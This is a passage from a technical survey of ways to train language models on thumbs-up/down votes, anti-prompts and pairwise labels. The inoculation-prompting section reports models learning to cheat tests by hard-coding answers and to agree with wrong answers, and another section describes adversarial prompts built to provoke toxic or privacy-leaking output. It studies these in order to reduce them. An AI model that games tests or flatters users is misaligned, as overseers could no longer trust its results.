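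BCO also differs from KTO in how it treats hard examples. When a downvoted response has an implied reward of 50, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0, BCO's push is proportional to 0.993, about 150 times KTO's 0.007. The stronger push helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong. There is conflicting evidence about which loss curve is better. The KTO version that used the logarithm of the logistic function, as BCO does, lost 11 points on GSM8K, but it kept KTO's reference point. Jung and colleagues consider that reference point a flaw because it can't fall below zero, which they argue holds the policy too close to the reference model.

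The 2025 version of the BCO paper tested the method on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. On ranked pairs, BCO performed about as well as DPO, and KTO generally did worse than both. Another test used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators scored each response for helpfulness. For BCO and KTO, the top score of 4 became a thumbs-up and any lower score a thumbs-down, while DPO received pairs ranked by the same scores. BCO outperformed DPO on all four models, and KTO did so only on the smaller ones. These labels resemble real votes more closely than labels made by splitting ranked pairs, because two mediocre answers to the same prompt can both count as bad. But the annotators scored every response, so the data had none of the selection bias of voluntary votes.

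### Estimating how hard each prompt is

A thumbs-down on an easy question is more surprising than one on a question that the chatbot usually gets wrong. Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO, builds this into the loss. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, kept the term $Z(x)$ that DPO cancels and trained a second network to estimate it. Their loss is

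$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the observed reward, which could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. The value function $V(x)$ equals $\tau\log Z(x)$ when training has succeeded. Because the loss is a square, it is lowest at a specific probability for each response, and pushing a bad response below that probability increases the loss.

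If $\tau = 1$ and the reference model answers one prompt well 20% of the time and another well 90% of the time, DRO's best policy changes the probability of each response as follows.

| Prompt | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (20% good) | × 2.02 | × 0.74 |
| Easy (90% good) | × 1.07 | × 0.39 |

A downvote on the easy prompt therefore reduces the response's probability much more than one on the hard prompt, while an upvote has a larger effect when the prompt is hard. KTO would treat the two downvotes alike if the responses had the same implied reward and were in the same batch.

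The second network has to learn $V(x)$ from other prompts, because one vote on a prompt isn't enough to estimate how often the model answers it well. The network's estimates would also reflect the voters' biases. If happy users seldom vote on database answers, the estimates for database questions will be too low, and DRO will push too weakly against downvoted answers to those questions.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons on the smaller model and 57.5% on the larger one. But DRO trained on the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above or below the average of its batch. Because that average covers different prompts, a decent answer to a hard prompt could count as bad. Although Richemond and colleagues tuned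 KTO's $\beta$ and not DRO's $\tau$, the largest of the three $\beta$ values they tried worked best, so a larger one might have worked better.

A test within DRO gives cleaner support for the idea. When Richemond and colleagues used a single value for each batch instead of separate values, the trained model's win rate against its starting point fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. They describe their study as limited in tasks and scale, and it leaves open how DRO would perform with only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response.

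### Later comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly still compares these methods on labels that aren't votes. *Humanline* (2025) made its KTO data by splitting DPO's pairs, and Jindal and colleagues did the same on UltraFeedback. They set KTO's reference point to the batch's average implied reward, which resembles BCO's threshold, instead of estimating it from mismatched pairs. This raised the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with using no reference point.

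Program tests give a better definition of a bad example, because code that fails them is wrong however it compares with other answers. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared KTO and DPO on the same pool of candidate programs, labeled by whether they passed tests. In one set of results with seven measures, KTO scored higher on five and DPO on two, and no difference exceeded 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. KTO's large advantage on GSM8K did not appear in this setting, where the labels were clean and every DPO pair contained one program that passed and one that failed.

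*Bathys* (2026), a project to train agents that search the web, also compared KTO with DPO. Its developers labelled whole search attempts as good or bad, using feedback from reinforcement learning and successful attempts by stronger models. KTO produced a stronger and more stable model. The developers caution that they compared two complete training recipes. Their DPO data paired complete, well-supported attempts with typical failures, so the choice of pairs could explain some of the difference.

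*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) trains models to suit individual users. Because negative examples also contain content that is good for everyone, its method subtracts an estimate of this shared content from the negative signal. The method outperformed the alternatives on several personalisation tasks. The same idea could help prevent training from penalising the correct code in the faulty database command.

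Han and colleagues trained a vote-prediction model on real users' reactions instead of applying a loss such as KTO's to them directly. A fair comparison on real votes would train KTO, BCO and DRO on the same upvotes and downvotes, and DPO on ranked pairs that annotators produced for the same prompts. People other than the original voters would judge new answers to a random sample of prompts, including the kinds of prompt where users seldom vote.

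## Anti-prompts: labelling bad text and steering away from it

A developer can train the model on downvoted answers marked with a label, the simplest kind of anti-prompt, and then ask it for the opposite. This training never has to make a particular text less probable, so it avoids the squeezing effect and the runaway penalties of reversed fine-tuning.

### What a label teaches the model

Suppose a developer has 100 answers to requests for a command that deletes inactive accounts. Eighty include the condition `WHERE status = 'inactive'` and 20 omit it. Users upvoted 76 of the correct answers and 2 of the faulty ones, and downvoted the other 22. A model that imitated all 100 answers without labels would omit the condition 20% of the time. If each answer followed a "good" or "bad" label based on its vote, the model would omit the condition 2.6% of the time after "good" (2 in 78) and 82% of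 the time after "bad" (18 in 22).

Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

Each answer's usual probability is reweighted by its chance of earning a good label. This gives the same ideal policy that PMPO aims for, but labelling approaches it by imitation instead of penalties, provided the model sees enough examples to learn the difference. The remaining 2.6% comes from the two faulty commands that users upvoted.

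### Conditional training

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested this approach, which they call conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used it to train models from scratch, with labels from automatic scorers instead of votes:

1. The training program split documents into sentences, and code into lines.
2. A scorer rated each sentence or line.
3. The program put a "good" mark before those that reached a chosen score and a "bad" mark before the rest.
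4. It trained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of this text, using the ordinary loss.
5. To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" mark and let it continue.

The marks are part of the training text, so the model learns to write them too. It could produce a "bad" mark halfway through an answer and follow it with an offensive sentence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes how to prevent this by setting the probability of the "bad" mark to zero during generation.

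The researchers tried to prevent three kinds of text. A classifier identified toxic sentences, a detector based on pattern matching and name recognition found personal information, and a style checker found badly formatted Python code. The toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and its average score for generated text fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with the researchers' method. The model did about as well as a standard one on tests of language understanding, though its output was somewhat less varied.

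Filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and makes several passes over the rest, was a strong competitor and beat conditional training on code style. But on code style and personal information, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did, and the researchers used closeness to GPT-3 as their measure of general ability. Direct tests sometimes gave a different result. On programming problems, filtering was the only method to match standard training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

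Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but barely helped with the other two problems. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad text, the unlikelihood model was by far the hardest to provoke into toxicity but the easiest to provoke into revealing personal information. Conditional training resisted both kinds of attack well. After ten rounds, its scores were up to ten times lower than standard training's, but they were still rising, so a persistent attacker would probably have got further.

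Korbak and colleagues graded the generated text with the same scorers that had labelled the training data, so errors in a scorer would not have shown up in the results. They also found that labels on individual sentences or lines worked much better than labels on whole documents. This is a disadvantage of using votes as labels, since a vote covers a whole answer.

Labels worked better when they were present from the start. The conditionally trained model produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model trained normally on half of the data and then with feedback on an equal amount. Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning good behaviour may be easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but say they lack strong evidence for this. Forum votes could be in the data from the start because they come attached to posts, whereas thumbs-downs on a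 chatbot's answers can only be collected once the chatbot exists.

They also hypothesize that conditional training is less prone to reward hacking, because it only teaches the model to imitate text above a threshold and gives it no incentive to exceed that threshold. They expect the method to need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant.

### Labelling the model's own answers

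A fixed set of labelled text has no labels for mistakes that the model starts making later. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by collecting and labelling new text in every round of training. It samples text from the current model, scores it, and sorts all the text collected so far into five equal groups, each with its own label. It then trains the model on all five groups with the ordinary loss and a KL penalty, and uses the top label to generate new text in the next round.

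The groups are always equal in size, so a fifth of the text gets the lowest mark even if all of it is acceptable. The top mark means only that a text was better than most of the others, so the standard for getting it rises as the model improves.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 Large by sampling 25 continuations of each test prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52.0% for the original model to 3.5% with Quark, compared with 4.4% with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supplied both the training labels and these test scores. Human judges also found Quark's text less toxic than the original model's, but they didn't favour it over PPO's on these prompts, choosing each as the less toxic in 12% of comparisons.

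Quark marks text with new symbols, whose meaning the model has to learn from scratch. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) used words instead, in a method called ALT. For toxicity, the five labels ranged from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". With the same version of the Perspective API, the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.4% for ALT and 1.8% for Quark. The paper also reports a 62% reduction in toxicity compared with PPO, but that figure is less reliable because PPO's score came from an older version of the API. Quark's average toxicity score fell by a quarter when the researchers measured the same model with the newer version.

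ALT also did well at summarising Reddit posts, where a reward model trained on human preferences supplied labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time, and Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time. ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO.

The method failed when Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the fixed labels with comments that GPT-3.5 wrote freely. The trained model beat the model it started from in only 51% of comparisons. A developer whose thumbs-down menu offers a few reasons, such as BlenderBot 3's "off topic", could use those reasons as ALT-style labels. Users' free-form complaints would be harder to use this way.

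### Control tokens against DPO

Labels did less well in a comparison on larger models. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets of ranked pairs they also used to test KTO. For the control-token method, they put a "good" token before the winning response in each pair and a "bad" token before the losing one. They grouped this method with SLiC, another alternative to DPO, and compared the two with DPO and a simplified form of PPO.

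As judged by GPT-4, DPO and the simplified PPO matched or beat the other two methods at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. At those sizes, only DPO and the simplified PPO produced answers at least as good as those in the dataset. No method improved much on ordinary fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so there was little room for control tokens to do worse than the other methods at those sizes.

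The labels may explain part of the result. When a losing response is nearly as good as the winner, the "good" and "bad" tokens mark almost the same kind of text, so prompting with "good" changes little. The experiment does not show how well control tokens would work if "bad" marked answers that were really bad.

### Steering during generation

A model that has learned what bad answers look like can also use this knowledge while it writes. In negative guidance, the program runs the model twice for each token, once with the normal prompt and once with an anti-prompt added, and moves the first prediction away from the second:

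$$\log \tilde p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{bad})\big]$$

Here $y$ is the next token and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The program then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose two tokens normally have a probability of 0.5 each, and the anti-prompt changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$, their scores are $0.5^2/0.8 = 0.31$ and $0.5^2/0.2 = 1.25$, which rescale to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

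The formula raises the score of any token that the anti-prompt makes less likely, including nonsense. If a junk token has a probability of 0.001 normally and 0.00001 under the anti-prompt, guidance multiplies its score by 100. The table adds this token to the example.

| Token | Normal prompt | With the anti-prompt | After guidance | After guidance with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of bad text | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
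| Typical of good text | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Junk | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0 |

If every step had the same 6% chance of producing a junk token, 95% of 50-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 5% without guidance.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold, which excludes tokens with very low probability under the normal prompt. In the example, requiring each token to have at least a tenth of the top token's probability would remove the junk and keep the other two. The probability theory behind the method doesn't justify the threshold, but the paper reports that it works well in practice.

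#### From image generators to text

Negative guidance comes from image generation. Early systems used a separate classifier to push a picture towards its description. Classifier-free guidance dropped the classifier and instead compared two predictions from the image model, one made with the description and one with a blank prompt. Users can steer the picture away from something unwanted by replacing the blank prompt with a description of it, such as "bad hands, bad anatomy", which is called a negative prompt.

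*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models, which need no special training for it because they can already write with or without a given prompt. The paper expresses the strength of the guidance as $\gamma + 1$, so a strength of 1 means no guidance.

Their main test of negative prompts used a chatbot called GPT4All. They steered it towards an edited instruction, such as one to answer sadly, and used its default instruction as the negative prompt. At a guidance strength of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the edited instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and the answers remained just as relevant to the user's question. This is good evidence that guidance can strengthen an instruction's effect. But the default instruction isn't bad text, so the result doesn't show that guidance can steer a chatbot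 away from the faults in a sample of bad answers.

Guidance roughly doubles the computation for each token, and too much of it makes the output worse. Sanchez and colleagues tried guidance without a negative prompt on a small programming model. In one attempt per problem, the model solved 11.0% of problems with no guidance (a strength of 1), 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2. The share it solved within 100 attempts fell from 22.0% with no guidance to 17.6% at a strength of 2. The researchers attribute such losses to reduced variety in the output.

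#### A separate model for bad text

*DExperts* (2021) keeps the good and bad text in two extra models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. At each step, it adds the difference between their logits to the main model's:

$$\tilde p = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Likra, the multiple-choice system from Hamdan and Yuret, uses a similar difference, but only to score finished answers. DExperts can generate new text because it applies the difference to each token.

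This design could avoid penalising the harmless parts of a bad answer. If the expert and the anti-expert have both learned the opening `DELETE FROM users` equally well, their logits cancel and the main model's prediction hardly changes. They differ at the next token, where the expert favours `WHERE` and the anti-expert favours ending the command. A developer could also retrain the anti-expert on new downvotes without changing the main model.

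In the toxicity test that Lu and colleagues used, DExperts reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%. But perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 11.3 to 32.4, which suggests a serious loss of fluency. Quark's perplexity was 12.5. Lu and colleagues took the DExperts figures from earlier work, so changes in the Perspective API may account for some of the difference in toxicity.

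### Using bad prompts to produce negative examples

An anti-prompt can also supply training data. In *Negative-Prompt-driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that the losing responses in ranked preference data are often not very bad. They scored the pairs in Anthropic's dataset with a reward model and found that the two responses differed by more than one point in only about a quarter of pairs, and by more than five points in fewer than 0.5%.

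Their method, NEAT, prompts the model to "act as a helpless and harmful chatbot", then removes that instruction and adds the answer to the training data, paired with the original question. A reward model scores this answer along with the others. Training then raises the probability of the best answer, lowers that of the worst, and applies a ranking loss to all of them.

Llama-3-8B reached an average reward of −3.43 with NEAT, compared with −4.05 with DPO and −3.91 with RRHF, which uses a similar ranking loss but without the generated answers. NEAT has an advantage on this measure because the same reward model guided its training. In a test of only 30 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated NEAT's answer higher on 18 and RRHF's higher on 9, with three ties.

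These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the negative prompt, because NEAT also samples new answers during training and penalises the worst one. Prompts for good answers may have mattered more, since a version that included them reached −2.56, a larger improvement than NEAT's over RRHF.

NEAT's penalty is also plain reversed fine-tuning, and it risks the squeezing effect because a chatbot would rarely give a deliberately harmful answer to an ordinary question. Qiao and colleagues also fine-tune on the best answer, partly to keep the model from drifting, and this may have been enough in their experiments.

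### Inoculation prompting

Training on bad examples can be safer if the prompts ask for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added such a request to each prompt when they fine-tuned models on bad responses, then tested the models without it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

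In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to the test shown in the prompt and failed on other inputs. A model trained on these programs normally learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on the given test, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four requests they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. They suggest that it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

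Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, closer to a mixture of upvotes and downvotes, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. The trained model reliably answered in French.

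They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The softmax calculation fits this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning raises a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises the probability of a bad token from 0.05 to 0.90 before training begins, the push on its logit falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Wichers and colleagues reduced a small model's tendency to agree with wrong answers by telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Choosing instructions this way failed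 in the fifth case, Qwen-2-7B, because that model did not follow them before training.

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request, and Tan and colleagues could bring back the suppressed behaviour fairly easily with other instructions. Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning, and Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

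The main obstacle for vote data is that the developer has to describe the bad behaviour, and a thumbs-down contains no description. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on toxic Reddit replies, asking for a mean or harassing reply during training reduced the model's later toxicity, but asking for one that would trigger a moderation system did not. Asking for "an answer that users will downvote" may fail for the same reason, because it also describes a reaction to the answer rather than what is wrong with it.

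### Downvotes as the bad label

Forum votes have already served as labels of this kind. The blog post on fine-tuning with Reddit scores used them directly. The control-token test by Ethayarajh and colleagues used them indirectly, through SHP's pairs of Reddit comments, but it pooled these with two datasets labelled in other ways, so its results can't isolate how well votes work. Automatic scorers or language models supplied the labels in the experiments on conditional training, Quark, ALT and NEAT, and the researchers who tested inoculation chose the bad behaviour themselves.

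For thumbs-downs to work as labels, each kind of prompt would need both upvoted and downvoted answers. The model is conditioned on the prompt as well as the label, so it can learn how upvoted and downvoted answers differ within a subject. A surplus of downvotes on database questions then doesn't directly train it to avoid database answers, which is an advantage over KTO. But if users never upvote database answers, the model has no example of a good one and has to generalize from other subjects.

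The votes would also need to be accurate, because a model that imitates upvoted answers imitates their faults. Crowdworkers rejected 10% of BlenderBot 3's upvoted messages and about 17% of all its messages, so perfect imitation of the upvoted ones would remove less than half of the bad messages. Negative guidance could remove more by exaggerating the difference between upvoted and downvoted answers, but it would also exaggerate the voters' mistakes. If refusals made up 10% of answers to some kind of request but 40% of the downvoted ones, guidance with $\gamma = 1$ would cut the refusal rate to about 2%, whether or not the refusals were justified.

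Selection bias has the same effect. In the earlier example, the chatbot used two answering styles equally often, and the worse style received 16 of the 25 upvotes and only 2 of the 7 downvotes. A model conditioned on the "upvoted" label would use the worse style 64% of the time. Steering it away from the "downvoted" label with $\gamma = 1$ would raise this to 89%. A developer should therefore have other people judge a random sample of the model's answers before increasing $\gamma$.

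## Votes compared with ranked preference labels

A developer who distrusts users' votes can pay annotators to compare responses instead. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids some of the errors in votes, but it gives no evidence of whether either response was good enough.

### What cancels in a comparison

A vote depends on the prompt as well as the response. People may downvote most answers to a hard question, for example, because even the better answers leave them stuck. Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $b(x)$ be the prompt's own effect on votes. A simple model of voting is

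$$P(\text{up} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) + b(x)\big)$$

When an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, $b(x)$ affects both of them equally. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big([q(x,y_1)+b(x)] - [q(x,y_2)+b(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)\big)$$

The prompt affects a vote, but its effect cancels in a pairwise label because both responses answer the same prompt. An annotator's general leniency also cancels, as long as one person judges both responses.

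In the following example every user votes and all the votes are honest. The table gives the share of votes that are positive.

| | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 90% | 80% |
| Hard prompts | 40% | 20% |

The good response does better on both easy and hard prompts. But suppose the chatbot sends hard prompts to a strong model, which writes good responses, and easy prompts to a cheap model, which writes poor ones. The good responses then receive 40% positive votes and the poor ones 80%. A developer who trained on these votes without accounting for the difficulty of the prompts would teach the next model to imitate the poor responses.

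Comparisons within a prompt still favour the good response. On easy prompts, the log-odds of a positive vote, which equal $q + b$, are 2.20 for the good response and 1.39 for the poor one. On hard prompts they are −0.41 and −1.39. The differences are 0.81 and 0.98, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would prefer the good response 69% of the time on easy prompts and 73% of the time on hard ones. Moving from an easy prompt to a hard one lowers the log-odds by at least 2.6, roughly three times the effect of quality, so the votes mainly reflect the prompt.

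The mismatch can be partial. The poor responses still get more positive votes if at least 64% of the good responses answer hard prompts and the same share of the poor responses answer easy ones. Unlike the earlier example of two answering styles, this one involves no selection bias, because every user votes.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a case of this problem, in which vote-prediction models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response. In a ranked pair, both responses follow the same conversation, so the user's earlier mood can't give either an advantage.

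Comparing two responses doesn't remove a bias that favours one of them, such as a liking for longer answers. *CharacterFlywheel* therefore filtered its pairs by the difference in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning those features instead of quality.

### What a comparison cannot show

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so two responses with qualities of 3 and 2 produce the same comparisons as two with qualities of −3 and −4. This means we can't tell from pairwise labels alone that both responses are bad, however many labels we collect. Votes would separate the two cases, because with no prompt effect, the first two responses would receive 95% and 88% positive votes, and the other two would receive 5% and 2%.

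This causes problems when developers treat the scores of a reward model trained on pairs as absolute. *CharacterFlywheel* first tried to find the prompts its model struggled with by selecting those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations received systematically lower scores, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. It then selected prompts where the scores of several responses varied most, because a difference between responses to the same prompt is meaningful even when their average is not.

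Annotators can often declare a tie, but a tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. The usual Bradley-Terry loss also doesn't account for ties. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) discarded ties before training a reward model, although people had called 30.9% of the pairs in one sample equal.

A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking annotators an extra question. In part of the annotation for *CharacterFlywheel*, annotators chose between two responses, tagged any that violated the character's description, and wrote a better response if both failed. The tags are absolute judgments, like votes, but they come from people the developer has instructed.

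A low share of positive votes doesn't prove that the model could have done better. In the example, the good response to a hard prompt received only 40% positive votes. Votes can show that users are unhappy with the answers to a kind of prompt, and comparisons can then show whether a different answer would be better.

### Meta's test of paired and unpaired labels

Even if votes came from careful people and covered all prompts fairly, a developer would still have to train on isolated responses instead of pairs. Han and colleagues measured how much worse training works without pairs. They used Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, in which every prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. To imitate votes, they randomly kept one response from each pair, so no prompt appeared more than once. They labelled that response 1 if it had been accepted and 0 if it had been rejected.

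They trained three reward models:

1. One learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, the standard method.
2. One had both responses from each pair in the same training batch, but used binary cross-entropy, a loss that judges each response separately.
3. One used binary cross-entropy on the unpaired responses, which is how Han and colleagues train on real reactions.

All three models then predicted the preferred response in pairs from the dataset's test set. The standard model was the most accurate. The model trained on unpaired responses was only about 3% less accurate, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 training samples. The 3% reflects the combined effect of unpaired data and a different loss function.

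The result is encouraging for votes, since a model that has never seen two responses to one prompt can still learn to choose between them. But annotators produced every label by comparing two responses, so the experiment tests the label format without the mistaken clicks and selection bias of real votes.

The random choice also removed the prompt effect. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of upvoted responses to a prompt and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the distribution of downvoted ones. Bayes' rule gives

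$$\log\frac{P(\text{up} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{down} \mid x,y)} = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)}$$

A vote-prediction model learns the left-hand side. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry training recovers the term $\log(p_+/p_-)$ as its score when the winning and losing responses to each prompt are drawn independently. A vote-prediction model therefore learns the same score plus the log-odds of an upvote on that prompt. In Meta's experiment, each prompt was equally likely to keep its winner or its loser, so those log-odds were zero. Real votes aren't guaranteed to be balanced this way, and using them could reduce performance by well over 3%.

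This also affects how to read the accuracy of models trained on real votes. Han and colleagues' heart-prediction model scored a chatbot message that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. But the messages came from different conversations, and users often leave hearts on friendly goodbyes, so part of that accuracy could come from recognising the end of a conversation. A test on several responses to the same prompt would show how well the model scores the responses themselves.

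### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

People don't always prefer the response they rate more highly. Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the ratings implied the same winner as the direct comparison.

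| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal both times | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A winner one time, equal the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagree in about 60% of cases. That figure overstates the conflict, because most of the disagreements involve a tie in only one of the methods. People reversed their preference outright in only 14.2% of pairs, but that is a third of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner.

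Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side had chosen "equal". Agreement between the human ratings and rankings in the table is 63% under the same scoring. Switching from ratings to rankings may therefore change the verdict little more than switching annotators does, though the two figures come from different samples.

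The annotators' explanations suggest that the method of collecting feedback also affects their judgments. For one instruction, annotators who compared the two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instruction. Inconsistent verdicts were most common when two responses were close in quality, where a small change in what people notice can reverse the result.

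The way people judge responses also affects which training data appears to work best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Human judges compared these with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people instead rated each response separately, the ratings model improved on Alpaca-7B alone by 5 percentage points and the rankings model by 4.3.

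The advantage of rankings nearly vanished, or slightly reversed, when the judges used ratings. A developer who compares training on votes with training on pairs should test the models with both ratings and pairwise comparisons, because pairwise comparisons alone may favour the model trained on pairs.

A seven-point rating contains more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of the responses received human ratings above 4. If users had voted on them instead, many pairs would probably have received two thumbs-up, and the votes would not have shown which response was better.

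### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Scores can be less informative than comparisons, even though anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that people may not make the same errors when they score as when they compare.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people. Some, chosen at random, estimated a number for each item, such as a person's age or the area of a circle, and the others chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the estimates into comparisons and counted how often each group put two items in the wrong order.

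| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
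| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*These tasks have no correct answer, so the figures measure disagreement between people.

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. Its advantage was very large for distances between cities but small for taglines and search results, the two tasks that most resemble judging a chatbot's answer. These results support using comparisons to train chatbots, but they don't suggest that comparisons will eliminate most of the noise.

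A comparison can be more accurate and still contain less information, because it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Shah and colleagues worked out how these effects balance. In their model, a score is an item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ affects the difference between two qualities, and the annotator reports only which item seems better. With $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ items, and $n$ large, the best method of estimating quality from scores has a worst-case average squared error of

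$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, the corresponding error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big(1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big)$$

where the true qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the qualities can be far apart relative to the noise, $\kappa$ is close to zero and the upper limit on the error is very high. The better item then wins almost every time, so the results contain little information about how much better it is.

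Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so once there is plenty of data, which method is better depends on how noisy each one is, not on how much more data is collected. The formulas are too loose to give a precise threshold. Since $\kappa$ is never more than a quarter, they guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when the error in the scores is at least nine times as large, though comparisons may be better at much smaller ratios. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgments of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing.

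Votes do worse than scores in this analysis. A score from 0 to 100 can include enough detail to make up for its noise, but a vote is as coarse as a comparison and also depends on each voter's own standard for a thumbs-up.

### What pairwise labels recover

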